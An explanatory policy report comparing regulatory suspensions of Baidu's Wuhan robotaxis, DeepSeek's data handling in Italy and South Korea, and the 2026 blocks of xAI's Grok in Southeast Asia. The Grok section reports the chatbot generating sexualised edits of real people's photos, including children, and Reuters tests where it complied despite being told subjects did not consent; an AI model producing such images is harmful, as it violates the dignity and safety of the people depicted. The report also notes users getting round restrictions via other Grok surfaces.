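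Baidu has not published a cause. The most specific explanation comes from a commentary on the same site, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), which says the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud computers, triggering a "minimum risk" routine that makes a car stop where it is. It also mentions several rear-end collisions, which are compatible with the police statement that nobody was hurt. An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily also thought the cars had stopped as a safety measure, and compared the incident with Waymo cars that halted in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025.

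If this explanation is right, every car in Wuhan did what its designers intended. Stopping is reasonable when one car on a quiet street cannot determine how to proceed, but when a hundred cars stop at once, some of them in fast lanes, the safeguard creates a hazard, as pulling over did in San Francisco. The helpline apparently had the same weakness, since it had to serve the whole fleet's passengers at once.

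### The local suspension and the national freeze

On 1 April Apollo Go's customer service confirmed that the company had stopped taking bookings throughout Wuhan. The next day an official at the city's transport bureau told reporters that the authorities were investigating the root cause, pressing the company to fix the problem, and would publish the results. It is unclear whether the city ordered the halt or Baidu chose it. Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, later reported that Apollo Go's operations in Wuhan were suspended while local authorities investigated. No authority appears to have published an order that states a legal basis, a duration or the conditions for lifting it.

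The national government responded publicly on 14 April. At a meeting, officials from the industry, public security and transport ministries urged local authorities to assess their own supervision of self-driving cars "in light of recent safety events", according to gov.cn's *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2026). Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the officials also planned to evaluate the technology's maturity and safety at national, local and company level.

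The official notice directed local authorities to conduct self-reviews, but companies were also affected. Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026), a regulatory database entry, lists firms that test or run robotaxis as the businesses the measures cover. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, cites the magazine Caixin as reporting that regulators had the industry inspect itself and that several operators slowed their expansion.

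On 29 April, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that China had stopped issuing new permits for cars that can drive without human intervention (carried by The Star as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). The freeze reportedly prevented companies from adding robotaxis to their fleets, starting new tests or entering new cities, and nobody knew how long it would last. The official notice of the April meeting did not mention a freeze, and the ministries did not answer Bloomberg's questions. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*).

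Two of Baidu's rivals, Pony.ai and WeRide, confirmed only that their existing services were running normally. Pony.ai added that its preparations in Changsha and Hangzhou were going to plan. This is slightly hard to reconcile with a ban on entering new cities, though a company can prepare without a permit.

The evidence that the freeze ended is similar. On 24 July another Bloomberg story, carried by The Star as *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), cited unnamed people who said that regulators had finished an industry-wide review in late June and that some cities were gradually issuing permits again. One of the first permits went to Momenta, a self-driving company, for trials in Shenzhen. Momenta itself confirmed that it could test there, according to Tessier's *Robotaxis en Chine* (2026). The permit did not let Momenta offer commercial rides without a safety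 driver, and other cities still had to complete their own safety evaluations before they approved new tests.

The freeze was quite likely real, because Bloomberg's account fits the public meeting in April, the slower expansion that Caixin described and the timing of Momenta's permit. Official statistics do not settle whether it happened as described. According to 郭 (2026), in *工信部：深入推进“车路云一体化”生产准入和通行试点*, officials announced at a ministry event on 27 July that Chinese authorities had issued more than 20,000 test permits to date, but a running total cannot show whether permits stopped between April and July.

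### A return without an explanation

Residents of Wuhan began posting pictures of moving Apollo Go cars in early July, some with safety drivers inside. At the start of August, people could book rides in three districts away from the busy centre. FintecDaily reported that some users in the city's economic development zone completed trips, while others in the Caidian district waited a long time without finding a car.

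The robotaxis appear to have returned in stages, first with safety drivers and then with passengers on simpler roads. But no authority published any conditions for moving from one stage to the next, or the findings that the transport bureau had promised in April. By early September, Apollo Go had not disclosed the cause of the failure or what it had changed.

The company did change its terms of use on 18 August, when it updated its risk notice to warn passengers that the technology was still being tested and validated. The notice listed network faults and lost communications among the known risks that users accept by booking a ride. Passengers were thus asked to accept the apparent cause of the March failure as a risk, without any public evidence that Baidu had fixed it.

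The extent of the return is also uncertain. 虎嗅网 reported that local officials, answering residents' questions in November, said Apollo Go was running road tests in the development zone to prepare for a phased return of its commercial pilot. This seems to conflict with the bookings in August, unless the city counted those rides as part of the tests or had since narrowed the service. Baidu kept growing elsewhere. It reported that its fully driverless rides in Shenzhen rose by about 170 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and by October Apollo Go was present in 30 cities worldwide.

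### Stopping one firm or holding back all of them

California suspended only the company whose car had caused harm. China's national freeze also covered firms that had no part in the Wuhan failure, but it let them keep running the cars they already had on the road.

One reason to include other firms is that they may share the fault. Any robotaxi that needs a connection to a control centre could stop when the connection fails, so after a hundred cars have done so, a regulator has good reason to check the others. Pausing new permits also keeps the problem from growing during the check. If every operator doubled its fleet before the check was finished, the next failure could strand twice as many people.

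However, the freeze did not apply to cars already in service. If regulators feared that Pony.ai's cars might also stop all at once, the danger came from the fleets then carrying passengers in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Otherwise, it is harder to see why Pony.ai should have had to wait. Regulators could have addressed the risk more directly by ordering every operator to cut the connection to a few cars on a closed road and report what happened. Rivals that passed could then have kept expanding.

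The freeze visibly hurt those rivals, but the damage is hard to measure. Shares in Pony.ai and WeRide each fell by around 2 percent on the day of Bloomberg's report, and Baidu's fell by as much as 3.9 percent. Neither rival had yet made a profit, and both needed to expand to have a chance of making one. A freeze of about three months is a modest setback for a company with cash reserves, but it also gives companies less reason to be careful. After the Cruise order, Waymo had reason to show regulators its full crash footage, since a company that did so could keep operating while a less candid one could not. A Chinese operator whose cars handle lost connections well gets no such advantage if permits are frozen for everyone.

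Chinese authorities do not always respond this broadly. In December 2025, a robotaxi from another company, Hello, pulled a pedestrian under the vehicle in Zhuzhou, according to FintecDaily. The crash resembled Cruise's, and Hello's local service stopped with no return date, but there is no report of a nationwide permit freeze. The Wuhan failure injured nobody but did lead to a nationwide freeze. Regulators did not publish their reasons. They may have reacted more to the number of cars and the public disruption than to physical harm, or they may have seen a fault in Wuhan that other fleets could share.

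### Published and unpublished grounds

California's regulations list the grounds for an immediate suspension in advance. These include unsafe performance, misrepresentation, and using self-driving functions that the company left out of its application. *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 228.20* also lists an open federal recall of the technology. The DMV had to match the facts of the crash to grounds on this list, and Cruise could have contested the match at a hearing. Other companies could read the order and check their own cars for the same behaviour.

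Pony.ai and WeRide had no comparable official account of the Wuhan failure, so their engineers would have had to rely on press reports to judge whether their own cars could fail in the same way. The companies also could not know what would end the freeze. Bloomberg reported that regulators had halted new permits for several months once before, in late 2024, to calm Wuhan residents who feared that Apollo Go would take taxi drivers' jobs, a concern no software update could have addressed. If the authorities do not say whether a freeze is a response to a technical fault or to public anger, a company cannot tell whether to repair its cars or wait for the anger to subside.

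Some people defend secrecy in cases like this because details of how to disconnect a fleet could help an attacker. The authorities could have withheld those details and still published the type of fault and the result of a repeat test. They could also have published the condition for Apollo Go's return, which would have given an attacker very little information.

California's advantage is smaller on reinstatement. It published why Cruise had to stop, but its only public standard for Cruise's return was that the department be satisfied. The clearest standard in either case is in a draft of China's mandatory national safety rules, which nobody has officially linked to Apollo Go's return. According to 凤凰网, the draft was completed on 16 June 2026 and would require a self-driving car to handle a failed connection safely with its own onboard systems. The site's commentator argued that Apollo Go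 would have to prove it could do this to win back the city's trust.

An inspector could test this by disconnecting a car on a closed road and checking whether it reaches a safe place to stop. Because that would cover only part of what failed in Wuhan, the inspector would also need to disconnect many cars at once, have people in them press the emergency button, and time how long the company takes to answer and to reach them.

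## DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea, 2025

DeepSeek, a start-up founded in Hangzhou, China, in 2023, released its R1 model in January 2025. Within days its free chatbot topped Apple's American app store. Data protection authorities in Italy and South Korea objected to how the company handled users' data. On 30 January 2025, Italy ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the order was still in force a year later. South Korea persuaded the company to stop new downloads on 15 February, and the app was back in Korean stores on 28 April.

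### Italy's order

On 28 January the Italian authority wrote to two DeepSeek companies, one in Hangzhou and one in Beijing. It asked what personal data they collected, from where, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they kept it on servers in China. The data of millions of people in Italy might be at high risk, according to Garante's *IA* (2025). DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to. It also said it had removed its app from the Italian app stores and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

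On 30 January, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, checked whether DeepSeek was still available. The app was no longer in Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations there, though only because of what it called "large-scale malicious attacks", and existing users could still log in. The authority concluded that the GDPR applied to DeepSeek because the regulation covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it. It announced the order that day in a press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (Garante, 2025), which called the company's reply "entirely unsatisfactory".

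DeepSeek's legal argument was weak. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that every data protection authority that considered the argument rejected it. But the Italian authority still had little leverage over the company. DeepSeek risked fines and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, but it had no representative in the EU and said it did not want Italian business.

It is unclear how fully DeepSeek complied with the order, which applied only to the two companies and did not require internet providers to block the website. The most visible change was the app's disappearance from Italian app stores. This happened before the order, although The Korea Times (2025) attributed it to the Italian authorities.

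### An order with no conditions for lifting it

Garante Privacy's order listed DeepSeek's faults but did not say what the company had to do to have the order lifted. DeepSeek had not properly answered the authority's questions, its privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data, it stored data in China without the required security, and it had no EU representative. The authority called the limit "definitive" but imposed it urgently, before finishing its investigation, and reserved any further decision until the investigation ended. DeepSeek apparently never met the authority to ask it to lift the order. OpenAI had done so after the order against ChatGPT, and had received its conditions within two weeks.

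DeepSeek later fixed some of the faults anyway. On 14 February it published a new privacy policy with a section for Europe that gave legal bases for its uses of data. On 21 May the Greek data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative, and a week later DeepSeek appointed Prighter, a firm in Vienna. Christakis and Raj found the Italian order still in force on 29 January 2026, and there is no report since then that the Italian authority has lifted it.

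Storing Italians' data in China would be the hardest fault to fix. The order does not specify whether DeepSeek would have to move the data elsewhere or only show that it was secure there.

In May 2025, Berlin's data protection authority asked DeepSeek to either withdraw its apps from German stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the GDPR's requirements for doing so. DeepSeek did none of these, so in June the authority reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. This is a sensible approach when a provider denies jurisdiction, since the app stores do not. But the notices were not binding, and Christakis and Raj report that both companies left the app in their German stores.

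Italy's competition authority had more success in a separate case about false outputs. It closed its investigation after DeepSeek made binding commitments to warn users more clearly that the chatbot can produce false information, according to the business news site PYMNTS, which cited Reuters. The commitments do not affect the data protection order, but they seem inconsistent with DeepSeek's claim that it did not operate in Italy, since the warnings would be unnecessary if Italians could not use the chatbot.

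### South Korea's suspension by agreement

DeepSeek launched in South Korea on 15 January 2025. The country's data protection authority, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), sent DeepSeek its questions on 31 January, the day after the Italian order. It had to use email because DeepSeek had no representative there. DeepSeek appointed one on 10 February and admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law when it launched worldwide.

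The PIPC had analysed the service and confirmed some of the problems that journalists had reported. It expected repairs to take a long time, so it recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service before making them. DeepSeek agreed, and the app was removed from Korean stores at 6 pm on 15 February, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025). People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website remained available.

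DeepSeek could have refused this pause, so it was not strictly a suspension order. But it was more than a voluntary pause like Meta's, because the PIPC proposed it and inspected the company while it lasted. The PIPC could also take tougher steps. *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea* (Lee, 2025) reports that when the PIPC issued its recommendations in April, it said it might open a formal investigation if DeepSeek rejected them.

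DeepSeek had reason to take that seriously. According to IAPP, the PIPC fined the shopping site AliExpress 1.97 billion won in 2024 for sending customers' details to foreign sellers without telling them. It also ordered the deletion of an AI model in a case against the payment company Kakao Pay, because of illegal data transfers to China.

### What the inspection found

The PIPC finished its inspection in about two months, compared with about five for an earlier inspection of six AI services. The table summarises the main findings and the changes DeepSeek had made by the time the app returned. The findings are as reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) and Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*.

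| Subject | What the PIPC found | What DeepSeek changed |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers abroad | It sent data to four companies in China and the United States without users' knowledge or consent | It disclosed the transfers and said users could refuse them |
| Text of prompts | It sent everything users typed to Volcano, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner | It stopped new transfers of prompts on 10 April |
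| Training | It used prompts to develop its AI and gave users no way to opt out | It added an opt-out on 17 March |
| Privacy policy | The policy was only in Chinese and English and left out details that Korean law requires | It published a Korean version |
| Children | It said it did not collect data from under-14s but did not check ages | It added an age check |

DeepSeek said it had used Volcano to improve security and the app's design. The PIPC replied that these improvements did not require the full text of users' prompts.

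It is still disputed whether DeepSeek recorded the pattern and rhythm of users' typing, which can help to identify a person. Its original policy said that it did, and South Korea's intelligence service said on 9 February that the app collected such data. DeepSeek told the PIPC that it had never done so and had written the passage before deciding what to collect. It then deleted the passage.

The PIPC issued two sets of recommendations on 24 April. For clear breaches of the law, it told DeepSeek to establish a legal basis for transferring data abroad, immediately destroy the prompts already sent to Volcano, and publish its policy in Korean. Where a breach was less clear, it recommended improvements, such as finding and destroying children's data, tightening security and appointing a proper domestic representative.

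If DeepSeek accepted the first set of recommendations within ten days, they would become equivalent to a binding order. DeepSeek would then have 60 days to report what it had done, and the PIPC planned at least two checks. South Korea's initial request thus led to binding duties to repair the service. Italy ordered a binding halt from the start but never said which repairs would end it.

### A return before the checks

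South Korean officials gave different accounts of who would decide on the app's return. In March the PIPC's chair, Ko Hak-soo, said both sides had to agree that preparations were sufficient (Asia Business Daily, 2025). In April Nam Seok, who ran the investigation, said DeepSeek could decide for itself once it had accepted and carried out the recommendations.

DeepSeek returned to the app stores four days later. *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance* (Lee, 2025) reported that the company had sent the regulator a formal notice of acceptance, but Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* described the acceptance as partial. A PIPC official said the regulator had not yet verified that the prompts sent to Volcano had been deleted, because it first needed to see the relevant documents.

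This deletion is much harder to check than the other changes. An inspector can install the app, type a few prompts and record where the phone sends data. This would not reveal what DeepSeek's own servers pass on or whether Volcano still had copies of old prompts. To check for those copies, the inspector would need Volcano's records or access to its computers in China. A representative in Seoul can hand over documents but cannot provide access to the computers.

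There is little public evidence of what happened next. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* (2025) marks the case as concluded on 27 November 2025, when the PIPC issued a finding during the final of a contest for good public administration. It is unclear whether the PIPC carried out both checks or confirmed that Volcano had destroyed the prompts.

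### What a halt on new downloads protects

By 16 February, the suspension had removed DeepSeek from South Korean app stores, but new users could still open the same chatbot in a browser. People who had already installed the app would have noticed no change, and DeepSeek could have gone on sending their prompts to Volcano until 10 April, almost eight weeks into the suspension. Asia Business Daily gives the date as 10 March, but even then the transfers would have continued for more than three weeks.

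The halt therefore slowed the growth in the number of people exposed to the fault but did not protect existing users, much as China's permit freeze left existing robotaxis on the road. When the halt began, the PIPC did not know how many people had downloaded the app. The PIPC told existing users to keep personal information out of their prompts and, if necessary, to delete the app, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*.

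A halt on downloads makes sense while an app is spreading quickly and the regulator is still working out what is wrong with it. It also encourages the provider to cooperate, since it cannot easily gain new users until it does. But by 27 March Ko had said publicly that the PIPC had confirmed a flow of users' data to ByteDance's cloud servers. The regulator could then have pressed DeepSeek to stop sending prompts to Volcano immediately. Existing users could have kept using the chatbot, which evidently worked without those transfers after 10 April.

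Neither country's measure affected the underlying DeepSeek model, which other companies can download and run on their own computers. Ko said the use of such models should be encouraged. If a Korean company runs the model itself, its users' prompts do not have to go to DeepSeek.

### Whether agreement achieves more than an order

South Korea obtained far more from DeepSeek than Italy did. In January 2026, ten months after Koreans got an opt-out from training, the European version of the service still had none. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference to the PIPC's record of tough enforcement, South Korea's stricter rules on local representatives and the value of the Korean market to DeepSeek. Ko said the company had told the PIPC that it considered the market important. DeepSeek's local representative also gave the PIPC someone to talk to during the inspection and someone to hold to the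 company's promises afterwards.

Italy issued its order after DeepSeek had denied that EU law applied, whereas South Korea made its proposal after the company had admitted its faults. DeepSeek's attitude may therefore have determined which method each regulator used, rather than the reverse, so the two cases are weak evidence that regulators should negotiate. Italy may even have helped South Korea, because DeepSeek received the PIPC's questions just after learning what a flat denial could lead to.

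Other cases also count against the idea that agreements work better than orders. OpenAI cooperated after Italy imposed its order, and ChatGPT returned in four weeks, while DeepSeek's negotiated suspension lasted ten weeks. DeepSeek ignored Berlin's request but obeyed the Greek order within a week. The Greek authority had asked for one easy step that anyone could check, which may have mattered as much as the order's binding force.

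DeepSeek treated the two countries differently, but this does not show what would have happened if Italy had negotiated or South Korea had issued an order, because the countries' laws, markets and regulators' reputations also differed, even though the software was the same. DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees and was facing questions from authorities across Europe, so it may have chosen one country to deal with first.

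The comparison also depends on which users the regulators were trying to protect. If DeepSeek obeyed the Italian order, Italians' new prompts stopped going to China, while existing users in South Korea kept sending theirs. If DeepSeek did not obey, Italians who still logged in through the website were not protected by a halt and did not get the opt-out that Koreans received.

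## Grok's image editing blocked in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, 2026

In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok because people were using its image editing to undress women and children in photographs. Indonesia blocked the chatbot on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. The blocks applied to all users, whereas South Korea had halted only new downloads of DeepSeek, so existing users could keep using the faulty app. By 1 February, all three governments that blocked Grok had restored access in exchange for promises of better safeguards. In late January, journalists in the United States and Britain still got sexualised images from two-thirds of their requests.

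### The feature and the scale of its misuse

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. When someone on X replies to a photo and asks Grok's public account to alter it, Grok posts the altered picture publicly. People can also use Grok privately, within X or through a separate app and website.

In summer 2025, xAI launched an image generator called Grok Imagine with a "spicy mode" for adult content, according to *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026). A feature for altering real photos on X followed on 29 December, according to *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* (Newswav). Two days later, Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. The New York Times reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with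 about 312,000 in the previous nine days (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

The newspaper estimated that at least 41 percent of the images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. It ran 525,000 of the 4.4 million images, all from the first week of January, through two AI models, one to pick out images containing women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual. Journalists then checked a selection by hand.

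The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, produced a higher estimate. It used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted over eleven days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the count as 12,995 sexualised images, or 65 percent, which implies about 3 million in total. The group counted images of men and children as well as women, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear, which probably explains much of the gap between the two estimates.

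The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few images, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that traces child abuse images, said its analysts had found sexual images of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok, according to Ashri's (2026) article in the Indonesian newspaper Kompas, *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm "Deepfake" di Indonesia*.

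Neither estimate shows how many of the people depicted had consented, and some users may have edited photos of themselves or asked for invented people. The campaign group is also not a neutral observer of Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its earlier research about X. A court dismissed the case, and Musk's appeal was pending in January 2026. But the newspaper used its own method and a narrower definition, and its estimate was of a similar order of magnitude. Both estimates also leave out anything users made in private.

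### What X changed, and in which versions

On 8 January, X limited image creation with Grok on its platform to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but those users could still alter photos of strangers to make them appear undressed.

X announced broader curbs on 14 January, which was already 15 January in Asia. They differed between the versions of Grok:

- The public account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid.
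- Inside X, users could no longer generate images of real people in bikinis or underwear if they were in a country where such images are illegal. Restricting a feature by the user's location is called geoblocking.
- For the separate app, xAI "is implementing similar geoblocking measures", according to X's post, which The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* quotes.

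The curb on the public account largely worked. Conger and colleagues found that the account ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Eight days after the announcement, they also found that the app and website still let users make sexual content in private.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, reached a similar conclusion. It analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, according to Desmarais in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. This does not mean that most showed real people. The researchers also found that users could get around the new restrictions by using Grok's website or Grok Imagine.

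### Three blocks of the whole chatbot

| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of block | 10 January | 11 January | 16 January |
| Authority | Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs | Communications and Multimedia Commission | Department of Information and Communications Technology |
| Law cited | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, Article 9 | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, section 233 | Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 |
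| What the authority first asked for | An explanation from X and concrete technical measures | Effective safeguards | An end to Grok's ability to generate pornography |
| What it accepted | A letter from X setting out planned measures | X's confirmation, at a meeting, that measures were in place | Pledges from xAI and a short official assessment |
| Date of return | 1 February | 23 January | 21 January |
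| Length of block | 22 days | 12 days | 5 days |

Indonesia's Article 9 requires the operator of an online system to ensure that it does not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited information, according to the ministry's statement as reported in Indonesia Window's *Indonesian government suspends access to Grok App* (2026). The law firm Makarim & Taira S.'s *New Regulation on Electronic System Organizers in the Private Sector* (2021) explains that prohibited information includes anything illegal and anything that unsettles the public, and that the ministry blocks operators that fail to comply. This very broad power suited the Grok case because the ministry only had to show that Grok made illegal images easy to produce, whoever had asked for them. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports the ministry's initial finding that Grok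 lacked effective safeguards against pornographic images based on real photos of Indonesian residents.

Malaysia's commission had first tried a milder step, sending X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January that demanded technical safeguards and better moderation. X replied on 7 and 9 January, mainly by pointing to its tools for reporting bad content. The commission said this "failed to address the inherent risks" in how Grok was designed, according to The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026). The commission was right to reject X's response, because users can only report an image after Grok has made it, and by then thousands of people may have seen it.

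The commission cited section 233 of a Malaysian act, which covers obscene and offensive content online. The commission's power to order blocks usually comes from section 263 of the same act, according to a general guide, *Text of Section 263*. Two days after the block, the commission also announced that it would take X and xAI to court for failing to keep users safe. It argued that the companies could be liable even though users had asked for the images, The Star reported in *MCMC to take legal action against X over explicit AI photos* (2026).

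The Philippines acted after X had announced its broader curbs. Renato Paraiso, who ran the country's cybercrime centre, told AFP on 15 January that the announcement would not affect the government's plans. The department asked the telecommunications regulator to have Grok blocked within 24 hours, and the regulator did so. Officials had no recorded case of anyone in the Philippines misusing Grok and described the block as a precaution, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026). The student newspaper FEU Advocate reported in *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content* that officials also relied on the Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009. Both acts are mainly criminal laws for punishing people who make or share such material, so they provide little guidance on when to restore access to a chatbot.

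In *Grok*, a commentary from a Singapore research institute, Trajano (2026) argues that the three governments could move quickly because they had already blocked sites over pornography, gambling and illegal sales. That experience also helps explain why they blocked the whole chatbot, since an internet provider can block a website but cannot switch off one function of a program that runs on xAI's computers.

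The blocks fitted the harm poorly, because most of the public harm had come from Grok's account on X, and X stayed open. Malaysia told internet providers to restrict Grok on the web and on mobile devices, according to The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026), and the Philippines blocked Grok's website, according to Venzon's *Philippines joins Malaysia and Indonesia in blocking Grok*. An internet provider cannot easily block one account on a social network without blocking the rest. If someone abroad used Grok to undress a Malaysian woman in a photo, people in Malaysia could still see the image on X.

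Indonesia's block was also slow to take effect. On the morning of 12 January, Ashri could still chat with Grok through its website and X, although only paying users could edit images freely. Ashri suggested the block was still too new to reach everyone, or that some people were using private networks to get around it. The minister, Meutya Hafid, did not say which Grok services the block covered or how long it would last.

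The blocks and X's own restrictions complemented each other. From mid-January X restricted Grok's public account, which the governments could hardly reach, while the blocks covered the website and app, where X had done the least. When the governments lifted the blocks, they therefore reopened the versions of Grok with the least evidence of a fix.

### What the Philippines required

Philippine officials described the condition for lifting the block in different ways. When the government imposed it, Paraiso said he wanted xAI to remove Grok's ability to generate pornographic content, especially content involving children. The head of the department, Henry Aguda, said Grok would not return unless it complied with "fair use policies on the Internet", a vague condition.

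Officials also gave different accounts of what xAI had agreed to. Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) quoted the cybercrime centre's announcement that Grok "will no longer use any content manipulation". Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026) reported a narrower pledge to disable the editing features that could be used for deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) and to exclude pornography. DZRH's *CICC lifts ban on Grok AI after xAI commits to safety reforms* added that the pledge applied to the local version of Grok. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) reported that the department mentioned only tighter restrictions on requests involving real people and stronger enforcement of xAI's rules.

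These pledges would need different checks. If xAI had removed photo editing, an official in Manila could have confirmed it in a minute by uploading a colleague's picture and asking Grok to add a hat. If xAI had kept editing and added filters, the official would have needed to try many requests with different wording and count how many got past the filters.

Of the three governments, only the Philippines said it had examined the safeguards before Grok's return. The cybercrime centre and the telecommunications regulator led a technical assessment with other agencies, and Paraiso said officials had found xAI's safeguards satisfactory. But the department relied on information from xAI to conclude that the immediate problem was solved. By 19 January, three days after the block, it regarded the issue as resolved and gave no details of the fixes, according to Technobaboy's *DICT acknowledges xAI's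 fixes, Grok set for comeback in Philippines* (2026). It still planned to meet xAI. Such a quick assessment could have confirmed that a feature was gone, but it could hardly have measured how well a filter worked.

### Malaysia's meeting and Indonesia's letter

Malaysia's commission gave X and xAI further guidance on 16 January, requiring comprehensive content moderation and security measures. On 21 January the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, chaired a meeting with X's representatives, who said the measures were in place. Fahmi told parliament the next day that people could no longer misuse Grok to generate sexually explicit or obscene images.

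The commission was more careful when it lifted the block on 23 January, saying it had considered X's explanations and "initial assurances" and would keep monitoring Grok, according to The Star. *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026), a report from the state news agency Bernama, quotes the commission as saying that "X has confirmed" the required measures. The commission had originally required effective safeguards to be in place, and it lifted the block on X's assurance that they were. Neither account mentions the commission testing them.

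Fahmi also told parliament that the commission had recorded 17 reports or complaints about Grok, including police reports and tags on social media. This count is a poor measure of whether the safeguards worked, because a woman whose colleague edits her photo in a private chat may never find out and so would not complain. The commission had itself faulted X for relying on users to report problems.

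Indonesia waited longest to restore access and was the most open about doing so before it had checked anything. X wrote to Meutya with plans to strengthen technical safeguards, restrict access to some features, tighten its internal rules and set up incident response procedures. The ministry began restoring access on 1 February, according to the Indonesian National Police's *Ministry Normalizes Grok AI Access Following X Corp's Compliance Commitment* (2026). Alexander Sabar, the official in charge of monitoring online services, called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision". He said the ministry would keep verifying the measures and could block Grok again if it found violations, as ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* reported.

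Indonesia thus required only the letter to lift its block, and the ministry would test the safeguards after the service had reopened. The ministry did not set a date for the first check or say how many failures would bring the block back. It also described X's plans only in general terms, so an Indonesian researcher who wanted to help with the checks would not have known which features X had promised to restrict.

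### The Reuters tests

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women, tested Grok in two rounds that month. They uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked Grok to show them in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. Reuters published the results on 3 February in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*, and The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes them in detail.

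In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. Grok complied even when one reporter described a male colleague as a survivor of childhood abuse who did not consent.

In the second round, on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts. Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate came from changes to Grok or from chance, and xAI did not answer its questions about what had changed. When Grok did not comply, the reason was often unclear. It sometimes gave an error message or no reply, or made pictures of different, apparently invented people. Only seven responses described the request as inappropriate.

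The reporters found that Grok's public account no longer produced as many images, but the chatbot still made them on request. Someone who checked only the account's recent posts would have concluded that the problem was largely over. A single request to the chatbot could also mislead. When Euronews asked Grok for a sexual image on 20 January, Grok refused and described xAI's new blocks, according to Desmarais.

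Reuters also put identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all of them refused. This suggests xAI could have prevented most of these images with existing methods. However, when Ashri tried a bikini edit in Jakarta, Gemini apparently went along with it, while ChatGPT raised objections.

The timing of the tests is awkward for all three governments. The first round began on the day X announced its broader curbs, when Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok and the Philippines was about to. By the second round, Grok had been back in the Philippines for six days and in Malaysia for four. Indonesia restored access four days after the second round and two days before Reuters published the results. The ministry could not have read them before restoring access, but it could have run the same test itself, which required only a few volunteers and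 a phone.

The Reuters tests do not prove that Grok still made such images for users in Southeast Asia. The reporters were in the United States and Britain, and X had promised stricter limits in countries where the images are illegal, so a user in Malaysia may have faced filters that the reporters did not. The reporters also did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the results don't show how Grok handled those requests.

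Still, location-based limits only partly protect against this kind of harm. Users can disguise their location, as some people in Italy apparently did during the ChatGPT halt, and the victim does not have to be a user. A man in London can upload a photo of a woman in Jakarta, and limits that apply only in Indonesia will not stop him. To protect its own residents, each government needed X to change Grok everywhere, but X had promised to do so only for the public account.

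### The case for letting Grok back quickly

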